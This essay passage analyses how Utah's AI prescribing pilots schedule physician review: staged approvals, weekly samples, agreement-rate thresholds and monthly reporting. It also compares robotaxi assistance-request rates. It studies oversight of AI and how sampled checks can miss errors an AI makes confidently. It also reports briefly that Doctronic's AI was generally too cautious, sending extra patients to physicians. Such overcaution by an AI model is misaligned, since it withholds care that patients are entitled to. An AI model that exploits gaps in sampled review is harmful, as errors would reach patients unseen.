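Utah's acne pilot sets the amount of human review in advance. Adults in the state can get prescriptions for topical acne treatments through an app run by the company Nolla Health. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data, and it does not treat severe acne.

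*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the AI's work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the second-stage reviews take place daily and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. It gives the second stage as 500 patients, which could mean 500 in addition to the first 100 rather than 500 in total.

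The schedule combines a capped total with a steady weekly charge. If each patient gets one prescription and the weekly sample contains s of them, the number of reviews after w weeks of sampling is

500 + s × w.

With a weekly sample of 20, these reviews outnumber the first 500 after 25 weeks. At five minutes per review, the first two stages take about 42 hours in total, and the third takes 1 hour and 40 minutes a week for as long as it lasts.

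A fixed sample becomes a smaller share of prescriptions as the service grows. Twenty reviews a week cover 2% of 1,000 weekly prescriptions but 0.2% of 10,000. The review rate per prescription could therefore tend to zero while the hours physicians spend on reviews each week stayed the same.

Most of this work needs no one on standby. Only the first 100 patients have to wait for a physician before they receive a prescription. Physicians can do the daily and weekly reviews in batches when convenient, but these reviews come too late to stop a bad prescription from being issued. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96% agreement, a physician would disagree with about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions before they were issued, and with about 16 of the next 400 afterward.

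These reviews are scheduled by patient number or date rather than requested by the AI, so they can reveal errors that the AI makes confidently. An agent that asks only when unsure would never bring such errors to anyone's attention. The random queries of Plaut and colleagues' agents have a similar purpose, but the mentor answers them before the agent acts. Random checks fall mostly on easy cases and can miss rare errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a weekly sample of 20 would contain a wrong one in fewer than one week in five.

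Another Utah pilot, run by Legion, combines scheduled reviews with referrals from the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must immediately pass a patient to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or severe side effects. Physicians also review the first 250 requests beforehand, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a random sample each month. To pass the first two stages, the AI must reach agreement rates with physicians above 98% and 99% respectively, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 decisions and 9 in the next 1,000.

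An agreement rate has to be compared with how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians disagreed on 4% of cases, an AI as good as either would also reach only about 96% agreement. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that, in early data from this pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the AI was generally too cautious. Excess caution protects patients but can send more of them to a physician.

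The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that physicians are less involved under such designs and that review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do before the next review. That harm is probably less for a skin cream than for many of the drugs Doctronic's AI can renew, which include treatments for hypertension, diabetes and depression (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

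Utah asks for the kind of numbers that robotaxi companies withhold. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic must report every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. From those counts, the state can calculate both the total number of requests physicians review and the share of all requests that they review.

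### Learning, easier work or a new rule

None of these observations isolates learning from other changes. Suppose a robotaxi makes 2 requests per 100 miles in cities and 0.2 on motorways. If it drives half its miles in each, it averages 1.1 requests per 100 miles. If the motorway share rises to 80%, the average falls by about half, to 0.56, even though the car has learned nothing. Expansion into unfamiliar cities could raise the average and hide real improvement.

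Growth also changes who uses a system. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers tend to give the agent less freedom. Anthropic suggests this may be why the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds while the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Company policy can change the numbers suddenly, as with auto mode or the end of prior approval at the 101st patient in Utah. Zoox told Markey that it may put fewer robotaxis on the road when its assistants are busy, so its request count also depends partly on how many assistants it employs.

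A company could isolate the effect of learning by replaying the same recorded situations with its old and new software, using the same rule for asking, and counting the requests. May Mobility already turns some past requests into simulations to train its assistants. But a replay would measure progress only on situations the fleet had already met, and a new city or a new kind of roadworks could still bring requests that the recordings don't cover.
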